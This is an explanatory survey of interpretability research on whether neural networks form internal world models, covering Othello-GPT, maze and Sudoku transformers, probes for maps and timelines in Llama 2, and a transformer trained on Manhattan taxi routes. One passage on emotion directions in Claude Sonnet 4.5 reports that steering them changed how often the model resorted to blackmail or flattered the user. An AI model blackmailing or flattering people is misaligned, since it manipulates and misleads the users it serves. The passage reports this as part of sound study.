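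Accurate predictions don't prove that a network has a world model. Tic-tac-toe has fewer than a million possible sequences of moves, so a program could store them all in a table, each with the board it leads to, and never make a mistake. If two orders of moves lead to the same board, the table has two unrelated entries. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use this example in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* and argue that saying the program has a model of the game would be unhelpful. They propose a definition based on what happens inside the network, while some other researchers judge world models by behaviour, as in work on a network trained on Manhattan taxi routes.

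### A definition and three conditions

The paper's main example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a real living room. A camera turns the state of the room into a picture, and a network turns the picture into commands for the motors. The world model, M, is a much simpler description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan.

There are two routes from the room to the floor plan. Someone who can see the room could mark the robot's position on the plan directly. Call this function φ. The other route goes through the network. The camera (α) takes a picture, the network's earlier layers (f₁) compute activations from it, and a simple function (g) reads a position from those activations. The network contains the world model if both routes give the same answer:

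φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The circles mean that the functions apply one after another, starting from the right. In practice, approximate agreement is enough.

Both φ and g have to be simple, or the definition would include everything. With no limit on g, a researcher could pick any function of the activations and call its output a world model. A very complicated g might also do all the computation needed to find the robot, which would show only that the activations hold enough information to find it. Usually g is linear, which makes it a linear probe. Often the only requirement for φ is that people can understand it.

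Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add three conditions to exclude trivial cases. One is that the world model must be *learned*, which it is only if no equally simple function can read it straight from the input. If the robot's input included its coordinates, a probe could find them in the activations, but the network wouldn't have computed them. It isn't always obvious that the input contains the answer. For many systems with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are enough to reconstruct the whole state. One check is to replace f₁ with a random function and see whether a probe does as well.

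A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can read it from the output. This condition excludes networks whose task more or less requires the model. For example, if developers train a network to report how positive a review is, we would strongly expect its activations to contain that information.

Finally, a world model is *causal* if the rest of the network uses it. This excludes a state that a probe can read but later layers don't use. An older network, trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, had one neuron that tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text when researchers fixed this neuron at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The neuron affected the sentiment of the output but didn't determine the next character, so this world model is causal but not complete.

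The definition covers only the current state of the world, not the ability to predict the effects of actions. It also doesn't require the world model to be in a small part of the network. The basic equation means that the state can be read from the activations, and only the causal condition requires an intervention.

### Othello-GPT

The usual test for a world model predates this definition. It comes from *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which tiles have discs, but finding their colours requires replaying the game.

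The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, with one token for each of the 60 tiles where a player can move, and no description of the board. The researchers trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. In games outside the training data, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the first version, 5.17% for the second and 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without the games that began with it, a quarter of the total. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

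They then trained probes to read each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes never got below a 20% error rate, not much better than the rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reached 1.7% on the version trained on random games, but stayed above 25% on an untrained network. Their best error rate on the version trained on championship games was 9.4%. Strategic play may need a less exact representation of the board, but the championship version also had about 180 times less training data, so we can't tell from this comparison why its error rate was higher.

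To test whether the network used the board, Li, Hopkins and colleagues chose one tile, for example one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the tile as black. They had to repeat this in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board. They then compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting both missing and wrong moves as errors. The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On a second set of boards, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This second set is the best evidence against a hidden lookup table, because no sequence of legal moves leads to those boards.

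Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. The poor results had seemed to show that the network stored the board in a complicated form. When the discs were labelled as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), linear probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with 75% for black and white in the same network.

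Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m × t = 1. Suppose a linear probe classifies the disc as black whenever am + bt + c is positive.

| Disc belongs to | About to move | m | t | Colour | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
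| Player about to move | Black | 1 | 1 | Black | a + b + c |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | Black | −a − b + c |
| Player about to move | White | 1 | −1 | White | a − b + c |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | 1 | White | −a + b + c |

The two scores for black discs add up to 2c, and so do the two scores for white discs. The probe classifies the discs correctly only if both black scores are positive and both white scores are negative, so c would have to be both positive and negative. A linear probe therefore cannot recover the colour from m and t, even though it can recover m perfectly.

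*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies with these labels, and also finds that the probe works on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT. A network evidently needs little computation to work out at least a rough version of the board.

The new labels also made interventions easier. To turn an opponent's disc into one of the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for that tile to the residual stream at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, a result similar to the earlier method's. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

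Othello-GPT meets all three conditions. The colours aren't a linear function of the moves, many different boards allow the same set of legal moves, and changing the board inside the network changes its predictions. But the board doesn't fully explain what the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 tiles were right with the earliest at which all the legal moves were. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes got the moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. When few tiles are empty, most of them may be legal moves, so a shortcut could be enough. Interventions on the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors. The network apparently combines a world model with simpler rules of thumb.

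### Mazes and Sudoku

For mazes, the state is which neighbouring cells are connected. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) studied two 6-layer transformers that solved about 95% of small mazes. Each prompt lists the connections between cells, separated by semicolons, then a start and a target. In the first layer, some attention heads copy the two cells of each connection to the semicolon that follows it. Using separately trained sparse autoencoders, the researchers also found features for these connections at the semicolons.

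One of the networks, which the researchers call Terry, has a single feature for each connection. The other, Stan, has two, one specific to that connection and one that is active for all connections. The researchers think earlier attempts to intervene with linear probes failed because a probe gives one direction per connection, and in a network like Stan, intervening along that direction would also disturb the shared feature.

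Switching on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the maze often made the networks draw a path through the wall. This worked more reliably than switching off the feature for a real connection. In Stan, adding a connection this way worked in 35% of cases, even though Stan failed when the prompt itself contained more connections than the prompts in training. These experiments are good evidence that the features are causal, but weaker evidence that the world model is learned, because the prompt already lists every connection and the first layer does little more than combine the two cells of each one.

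In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on the steps a computer program takes to solve Sudoku puzzles, including wrong guesses and corrections. Each token places one digit in one cell. The network solved 97.5% of new puzzles completely.

Probes that predicted the digit in each of the 81 Sudoku cells reached only 80% accuracy at the token that marks the end of the clues. Probes that predicted which digits were still possible in each cell were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. Probes that predicted whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or 3×3 box were also perfectly accurate there. This took 243 probes, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes.

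The rules of Sudoku explain the difference. Suppose that an empty cell's row contains 1 and 6, its column contains 2, 3, 4 and 5, and its box contains 3, 5, 7 and 9. The digit 3 appears in two of these three groups, 6 in one and 8 in none. A digit is possible only if it appears in none of them, so a linear probe can test each digit by adding up three numbers, one for each group. It can't read a cell's contents in the same way. If the row, column and box all contain a 3, the cell itself may hold it, or the cell may be empty and the 3s may be in three other cells.

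Although the probes for possible digits were perfect, their directions suggest that the network combines row, column and box features instead of having 729 separate features, one for each cell and digit. Kniazev and Fijalkow compared the probes' directions for the same digit in different cells. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles, was about 0.33 for cells that shared one group, 0.65 for two, and close to zero for none. These values are almost exactly what we would expect if each direction were the sum of three vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, one each for the row, column and box. Two such sums have a similarity of 1/3 if they share one vector and 2/3 if they share two.

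To see whether the network used these directions, the researchers changed the activations to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already in the cell's row, column and box. The network's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. But making the same change in earlier layers, where the researchers say the representation hadn't yet formed, also changed the prediction in at least 95% of cases, so a changed prediction isn't very specific evidence that the network used the directions. The attention heads provide better evidence. Some middle-layer heads each attend mainly to one region of the board and lower the scores of digits already there. Replacing the output of three such heads with its average raised the scores of illegal moves in their own regions by 0.9 to 1.7 and slightly lowered them in other regions.

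In the last MLP layer, 91 of the 3,456 neurons detect cells with a forced digit, meaning only one digit is still possible. Each of these neurons corresponds to one cell, and every cell has one or two. An active neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about 3, which in effect selects the cell. Earlier layers already rank the right digit first in almost 99% of cases, so the neuron doesn't have to distinguish between digits.

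Kniazev and Fijalkow tested these neurons on boards with two forced cells, using one cell as a matched control for the other. Neutralising the neurons for one cell lowered the probability of the right move there by 0.59, while the score of the move in the other cell rose slightly. All these results come from one network and one kind of puzzle, so it is unclear how often networks organise their state around the rules of a task.

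It does show that researchers can be misled if they probe only for the structure they expect. If they had trained only the cell probes, they would have concluded that the network keeps a rough and faulty picture of the board. If they had stopped at the perfect probes for possible digits, they would have found the right information but not the units the network uses, and might then have looked for 729 parts to remove or edit. In Othello-GPT and Stan, too, the first choice of labels or directions missed a representation that other methods found. A failed probe rules out only one way of storing the state, and a successful probe doesn't show that the network divides the state up as the probe does.

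### Maps and timelines in language models

Unlike a network trained on one game, language models learn from text about almost everything. In the best-known search for a world model in them, *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave the Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the last token. They also trained probes to predict the years in which 37,539 historical figures died, and ran similar tests on four other datasets. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the probes explained 91% of the variance in location and 84% in year of death.

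But the probe, rather than the model, might have supplied the map. If a model only represents which country each place is in, a probe can learn to add 46 to the latitude for France and 36 for Japan, and it will put every place near the middle of the right country. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. They measured error as the share of places that were closer to the predicted location than the right place was, so a random guess scores 0.5. Leaving a country out raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes often placed the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, and noted that a hierarchy of regional features could produce the same result.

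Gurnee and Tegmark also intervened on individual neurons. In one experiment, they chose a neuron in the 7-billion-parameter model whose activation correlated with release dates, and fixed that activation while the model completed sentences about when a famous song, film or book was written. The model gave different decades when the activation was fixed at different values. This shows that the neuron can affect an answer about dates, but not that the model uses a whole timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark describe their maps and timelines only as ingredients of a world model.

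The hardest condition for these maps to meet is that they be learned. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that simple counts of which words appear near each other contain a rough linear map of the world, so the map may be in the data from the start. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how it gets there, starting from the observation that how often two months or two places appear together depends mostly on the distance between them.

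As an example, each pair of the four seasons can be given a made-up score for how strongly the two are associated in text: 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbours and 0 for opposites. Methods that learn word vectors from such scores choose the vectors so that each pair's dot product roughly matches its score.

| Season | With winter | With spring | With summer | With autumn | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
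| Winter | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Spring | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | (1, 0, 1) |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | (1, −1, 0) |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | (1, 0, −1) |

These vectors reproduce every score exactly. The first number is the same for all four, and the other two put the seasons in order around a circle, although the method is given no information about the calendar. For years, which don't repeat, Karkada and colleagues derive a series of waves along the timeline instead of a circle. A linear probe can combine these waves to recover the year, and each additional wave makes the estimate more precise. They found the predicted shapes in simple word vectors and in large language models. The shapes in word vectors remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words also vary with the time of year.

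A probe that predicts only the year may therefore miss some of this structure. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a probe that fits several smooth functions of the date at once and applies it to release dates in Llama 2 7B.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) examined how much language models add to what word counts provide. Barenholtz repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's tests with static word vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears, and averaged the vectors of the words in longer names. Another test used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish between places or people with the same name. The table gives the results for places and people that have an article vector.

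| What the probe reads | Variance explained, latitude / longitude | Median error | Variance explained, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 48% / 55% | 3,480 km | 54% |
| Article vectors | 79% / 79% | 2,448 km | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B activations | 89% / 90% | 758 km | 82% |

The comparison favors the article vectors, because each one is already tied to a particular Paris or Washington, while Llama has to infer which is meant from the name. Even so, their results show that word associations alone can explain most of the variance. Llama's error for places is smaller, but much of that improvement comes from putting places in the right country. Always guessing the average location of a place's country would explain about 96% of the variance. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama's activations that was linearly predictable from the country, the original measure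 fell to almost zero.

A new probe trained on what was left still put places within a country in roughly the right order, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. But when Barenholtz left a continent out of the probes' training data, probes on both Llama and the static vectors did worse than always predicting the continent's average location. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes had done better with a missing country, whose neighbours were still in the training data. Together, these results fit a set of regional features with some order inside each region better than they fit a single map with global coordinates.

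Llama may still have a model of the world. Word counts carry information about geography because people write about the real world, and a network could learn a better representation from the same text. But the evidence for the linear maps is mostly that probes can read them, and word vectors pass much of the same test. The evidence for a board in Othello-GPT is stronger, because linear probes can't read the board from an untrained network, and editing individual tiles in the trained network's representation changes which moves it predicts are legal, as expected.

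### Tracking a situation in a story

Maps are also a poor test of whether a language model keeps track of a situation, because the locations of cities don't change during a prompt. In a story, as in a game, the situation changes. If someone moves a key from a drawer to a box, a reader has to update the key's location, and may also have to remember that another character still believes it is in the drawer.

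An early experiment of this kind, from 2021, used language models further trained on descriptions of actions in a small, restricted setting. Probes could read the state those actions led to from the activations much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this result to define a *local* world model, one that explains the network's behaviour only for some kinds of input. They suspect that this is the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system, since a world model that tracks the objects in one kind of story may do nothing when the prompt is a recipe.

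More recent work has extended to commercial-scale models. Barenholtz describes a 2026 study in which Sofroniew and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average for the others. The resulting directions predicted what a character was feeling. Shifting the activations along these directions changed the model's behaviour, including how often it resorted to blackmail or flattered the user.

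A story about despair that never names the emotion may still contain words that usually go with it, such as mentions of an arrest, a lost job and a divorce. Barenholtz tried static word vectors on similar stories about 12 emotions, written by another model because the originals weren't available. Averaged over each story, the vectors identified the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Much of what a probe reads from a story could therefore come from the story's vocabulary. The study of Claude also included scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Barenholtz says that averaged word vectors can't test those scenarios, and that evidence about the model itself is most likely to come from them and from interventions.

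Tests of whether a model tracks objects or beliefs can be stricter still, because the same words in a different order can describe a different situation. "She moved the key from the drawer to the box" and "She moved the key from the box to the drawer" have the same average word vector. A probe that finds the key in both cases must be reading something the network computed from word order. Barenholtz lists work from 2024 that used probes to argue that language models represent what a character believes, but a successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses that representation to continue the story.

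The interventions on Claude also affect behaviour, but their effects can't be checked as precisely as those in the games. In Othello-GPT, researchers can check the model's representation of the board tile by tile. After changing one disc in it, they can list every move that should become legal and count the mistakes. A change along an emotion direction in Claude makes some kinds of behaviour more or less common, but there is no rule for calculating by how much. A character's feelings also have no exact correct value, only the label that the story's author started from. The results from Claude are therefore evidence for directions that track something about a character and affect what the model does.

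## Is a world model one self-contained part?

By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, a network can have a world model without having a single part that stores the state, updates it and chooses what to do next. The most detailed evidence on whether one part does all three comes from a network trained on routes through Manhattan. One group of researchers tested its routes and concluded that it had no coherent map of the city, but two years later another group looked inside the same network and found an accurate one.

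### Judging a map by the routes

In 2024, Vafa, Chen and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets and trained transformers on routes through it (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*). Each route lists the starting point, the destination, the moves, such as N or SW, and a final token for arrival. It doesn't name the intersections along the way, so the network has to infer the current intersection from the moves. Some of the networks learned from the shortest routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Another, later nicknamed TaxiGPT, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 91 million random walks. Its next move was almost always legal, and about 99% of its complete routes were valid.

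Legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column holds 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. It can make an illegal move only when a column is full, so a good test has to look many moves ahead.

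The compression metric tests whether a network treats two routes alike when they lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A network with a map should do so, because any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other. The researchers pick two such routes, A and B, and have the network complete route A 30 times. The pair passes only if, after route B, the network gives every token in all 30 completions a probability above 1%. TaxiGPT scored 50%, and the networks trained on shortest routes scored 10% or less.

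This is a strict test. If each completion has L tokens, and each token independently has a chance q of falling below the threshold, a pair passes with probability

(1 − q)^(30L)

With L = 50 and q = 1/2,000, only 47% of pairs pass. Lowering the threshold from 1% to one in a million raised TaxiGPT's score to 99%. But the network then accepted so many illegal moves that it detected only 11% of the continuations that distinguish one intersection from another, down from nearly all of them.

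The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by TaxiGPT's routes between 6,400 random pairs of places. Whenever a move was impossible on the real map, their algorithm added the street that allowed the largest number of the moves that followed. The resulting map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers added random errors to valid routes at the same rate as TaxiGPT's errors, the algorithm drew a much more accurate map, so TaxiGPT's mistakes didn't look like occasional slips.

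Finally, they forced the taxi to take detours. At each step, there was a 75% chance that they replaced the network's move with the legal move it ranked lowest. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 51%. For the networks trained on shortest routes, the share was 6% or less even when detours replaced only one move in ten.

Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map. MIT reported in *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) that the model gave near-perfect directions without forming an accurate internal map. That is a claim about the inside of the network, but the tests covered only its outputs. By the researchers' own definition, a network recovers the map if it accepts exactly the routes that the streets allow. This definition also concerns outputs, so TaxiGPT fails it regardless of what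 its activations contain.

### The map in the activations

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for the map directly in the residual stream. For each of the 4,516 intersections, they averaged the residual stream over many visits, then subtracted the average over all intersections to get a direction for that intersection. At layer 18, the closest average matched the taxi's current intersection 99.7% of the time.

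To find out whether the network uses these directions, they "teleported" the taxi. Suppose that it is at intersection X, just south of its destination, so the right move is N. Another intersection, T, is just west of the same destination, so the right move from there is E. The researchers changed the activation vector h at layer 11 to

h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X

where u_X and u_T are the directions for the two intersections. If the network uses them to locate the taxi, it should now choose E. In a set of 200 such scenes it chose the move that was right for T 93% of the time, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used random intersections. The test worked in more than half of the available scenes for 94% of the intersections they could test. Directions from a trained linear probe never did better than 59%, even though the probe could read the position accurately.

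A map also shows which streets join the intersections, and two tests provide evidence that the network represents these connections. In the first, Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's direction to an otherwise averaged prompt, gave the network a move and checked which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of 8,934 streets, and the correct one was in the top five for 93.3%. In the second, they trained a probe for each of the eight moves to predict the next intersection. The probes were right 89.2% of the time for starting intersections left out of training, compared with 0.03% when the researchers shuffled the answers.

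The evidence for streets is a little weaker than the evidence for positions. When the researchers followed a smaller version of the network through training, the probes for streets kept improving while results on the intervention test got worse. They suggest that the test's artificial prompt gives the network only one earlier position, while the network normally relies on many. That would explain the decline, but it means the more dependable evidence for streets comes from probes alone.

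### Keeping track of the position and the goal

To use its map, TaxiGPT must track the taxi's current position. It could do this by replaying every move from the start or by updating a recent position. To tell which, Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information from the activations at all earlier moves and had the network process the latest token again. On rides of 27 to 34 moves, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 60% when they kept the most recent position, 91.7% when they kept the last six, and 99.2% when they kept the last twenty. Erasing the same number of random dimensions had no effect, and erasing the information about which moves the taxi had made lowered accuracy only to 99%. The network evidently works out its current position from a window of recent positions.

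The network also needs the direction to the destination. The researchers sorted ride states into 16 groups by the compass bearing from the taxi to its destination, averaged the activations in each group and used the averages to construct a two-dimensional plane. The angle of an activation vector within this plane gave the bearing with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they set the angle and let the network drive for 12 moves, it travelled in the chosen direction, again with a median error of 18.1 degrees.

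They then deleted this "goal compass". For destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the network still followed the streets, with at least 99.5% of its moves legal, but the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%. Deleting a random plane instead left the arrival rate at 94%.

### How an accurate map leads to illegal turns

TaxiGPT stores its intersections in superposition, as overlapping directions. The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, but 244 of them hold 90% of the variance among the 4,516 directions. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48.1 degrees, so activating one intersection partly activates others.

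A simplified calculation shows when this causes a mistake. Let s be the strength of the signal for the taxi's true intersection, and let c be the cosine similarity between that direction and a wrong one. The wrong intersection gets a reading of cs from the overlap, plus some noise n. It beats the true one when cs + n > s, or

n > (1 − c)s

The table applies this to the median signal strengths that Beckmann and colleagues measured in three kinds of mistake. A cosine of 0.67 is the average for a direction's nearest neighbour, and a cosine of 0.08 means the two directions are almost unrelated.

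| Kind of mistake | Signal strength | Noise needed if c = 0.67 | Noise needed if c = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless slip | 360 | 119 | 331 |
| Slip to a related intersection, with an illegal move | 244 | 81 | 224 |
| Slip to an unrelated intersection, with an illegal move | 171 | 56 | 157 |

Typical noise during harmless slips was about 56. Among thousands of competing intersections, a few will have noise well above that, so a close neighbour can sometimes win even when the signal is fairly strong, while an unrelated intersection can win only when it is weak.

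When a neighbour wins, it often does no harm, because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. The intersections fall into 104 groups according to which moves are legal there, and 91% of the directions are closer to their own group's average than to any other group's. Beckmann and colleagues call this arrangement affordance packing. A network that mistakes one intersection for a close neighbour will usually still make a legal move, and the look-back window can correct its position afterwards. In harmless slips, the wrong intersection typically had all the same legal moves as the true one, but it typically shared only a third of them in slips to related intersections that ended in an illegal move.

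The protection may be a side effect of the order in which the network learned. By step 3,000 of 300,000, the smaller network had learned the right set of legal moves for 98% of intersections, but only 22% of intersections were reliably readable. Grouping intersections by legal moves quickly improves predictions, and the network may have kept those groups as it learned to tell the intersections within each group apart.

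### Testing the explanation

The map-drawing experiment used pairs of places a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. Beckmann and colleagues call this the stress test, and found an illegal move in 8.5% of its rides. More than half of these illegal moves happened when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Such states made up 5.4% of the stress test and 0.1% of the training distribution, and the position signal was especially weak in them. Detours also lead to these unfamiliar states, and 25.6% of rides in the detour test included an illegal move.

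If the signal is the problem, strengthening it should help, so the researchers added the direction for the true intersection at layer 11 after every move.

| Measure | Unaided network | With the true position added |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides with no illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Detour rides that stop at the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 52% | 69% |

(The detour figure for the unaided network is higher than the 51% that Vafa and colleagues reported, with a standard error of 5 points. It isn't clear why.)

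Separate tests examined states just before an illegal move in the stress test. Removing the noise around the position signal in these states lowered the probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the kind of mistake. In the detour test, random edits of the same size lowered it by at most 9%. Steering the network towards a wrong intersection produced illegal moves in up to 48% of cases, and all of these moves were legal at that intersection. This helps explain the strange map, because the algorithm that drew it assumed that the network tracked the taxi's position correctly. If the network applies the streets of one intersection while the taxi is at another, the algorithm draws a street that doesn't exist. The earlier comparison with random errors doesn't rule out this explanation, because random errors don't follow this pattern.

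The low compression score has a similar explanation. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, the network had located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The score fell from 98% for destinations up to 4 moves away to 17% for those more than 60 moves away, while illegal moves rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. So the metric mostly measured how well the network handles long rides, not whether it recognises that two routes have led to the same place.

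These experiments are strong evidence that TaxiGPT often fails because it loses track of its position. Adding the true position helps diagnose this fault but isn't a practical repair, because it supplies information the network should have computed itself. Even with the true position added, more than a quarter of detour rides still fail. In the detour test without it, 10.7% of rides ended with the network stopping in the wrong place.

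For someone who wants to use the network, the original results stand, because even with an accurate map at layer 18 it can still try to turn into streets that don't exist. The behavioural tests also ranked the networks correctly. Those trained on shortest routes did much worse than TaxiGPT, and Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% to 17% of the intersections in them. When Vafa and colleagues applied the compression metric to Othello-GPT, the version trained on random games scored 98% and the version trained on championship games scored 0%. Probes had also found a more accurate board in the random version. Vafa and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply to the 2026 analysis so far.

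### Several capacities, but not several parts

Beckmann and colleagues argue that researchers should study a network's "world modeling", meaning the separate capacities through which it represents its surroundings and uses what it represents, instead of asking whether it has a world model. An illegal or unhelpful turn could come from a missing street, a mistaken position or a poor choice among legal moves, and the route alone doesn't show which. A network can also have one capacity without another. Without its compass, TaxiGPT represents the streets but can't find its destination, while the networks trained on shortest routes have a working compass but a poor map.

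This approach could make the claim of an accurate map too easy to defend, since any failure can be blamed on some other capacity. The TaxiGPT study avoids this problem because it measured the position signal separately from the illegal moves and then changed that signal. Networks can also fail its tests for a map, as those trained on shortest routes did.

Some of the disagreement is about what "world model" means, since TaxiGPT can have one in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense and still fail the test of its outputs. Talking about capacities is useful mainly because it leads to more specific predictions. For example, if the problem is a weak position signal on long rides, training on more long rides should help more than training on more short ones. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training on long rides but don't report trying it.

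Researchers can tell these capacities apart, but that doesn't mean the capacities are separable parts. The compass comes closest, because deleting its plane from the activations removes most of the ability to reach distant places and leaves legal moves intact. However, the plane only holds a bearing, and the layers that compute the bearing from the taxi's position and destination are still in the network.

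The map and the position tracker are much more closely entangled. The direction for an intersection records where the taxi is and also raises the scores of the moves that are legal there. Erasing those directions to remove the tracker would also remove the knowledge of which moves are legal. No experiment has deleted the street map from the weights while keeping the tracker, or run any of the three capacities outside the network.

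### Does the network use its model for new tasks?

A network that performs its original task reliably might still be unable to use its world model for other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested how networks generalise when they learn a new task from a few examples. In Othello, for instance, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and examined its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A network that generalises from the board should give the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same board, and often different predictions for sequences that lead to different boards.

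Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on Othello treats identical boards alike and tells different boards apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, while a transformer that had never seen the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained transformer was especially likely to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues see this as a sign that it relies on a less detailed description of the game than the full board.

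Affordance packing in TaxiGPT suggests another reading, because a network can group states by their legal moves and still distinguish the states within each group. The Othello results give this some support. When the researchers trained both transformers to predict which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The first network evidently had information about the board that it could use, even if it didn't use it by default with only 100 examples.

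In their best-known test, they trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For each of five samples of solar systems, they searched for the formula that best fitted the transformer's predictions. They got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. When they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search on its predictions found Newton's law every time.

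*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to how the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with a separate token for each, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate positions it couldn't calculate distances. Liu and colleagues used a simplified version of the task with continuous coordinates, added noise to the inputs during training, and varied how many past positions the network could see.

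| Past positions available | Variance explained, shape of the ellipse | Variance explained, force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | about 90% |
| 2 | about 90% | 99.9% |

Given a long history of positions, the network apparently fits an ellipse to the orbit and continues it, as Johannes Kepler did, but given only two positions, it represents the force, as Isaac Newton did. The network that failed to represent the force precisely had a different model that predicted orbits better, so a test for one world model can miss another. These results come only from linear probes, and the original concern remains, because a model that only continues ellipses would be a poor basis for predicting forces.

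### Beyond one street grid

The finding about training data has some independent support. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 4×4 grids. Every prompt gave the locations new names, so the network had to build each map from the prompt. In a network trained on random walks, they erased the activations for all past directions at different layers. Erasing them in early layers stopped the network from completing loops of 4 to 12 steps, but erasing them from layer 8 onwards did no damage. By then the network had combined the information into positions on a map. In its last layers, locations with the same available moves clustered together, much as in TaxiGPT. Networks trained to find shortest paths, however, depended on the directions in every layer.

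Whether the results extend to general language models is much less certain. TaxiGPT has a few thousand possible positions and fixed rules, so researchers can average over visits to each position and check every move. Nobody can list all the situations a story or conversation might describe, or find a direction for each. A general language model also represents far more than one city in the same activations, and its capacities might overlap more or less than TaxiGPT's do.

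The behavioural evidence from language models is also old, and current models are much more capable. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave several models logic puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but it often accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected it after an equivalent set. It scored only 21% on compression, which measures this kind of consistency. In the 2025 physics study, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions of planets and a few force values without saying what the values represented, and most of the models' predictions of the remaining values were poor. That study covered only five solar systems.

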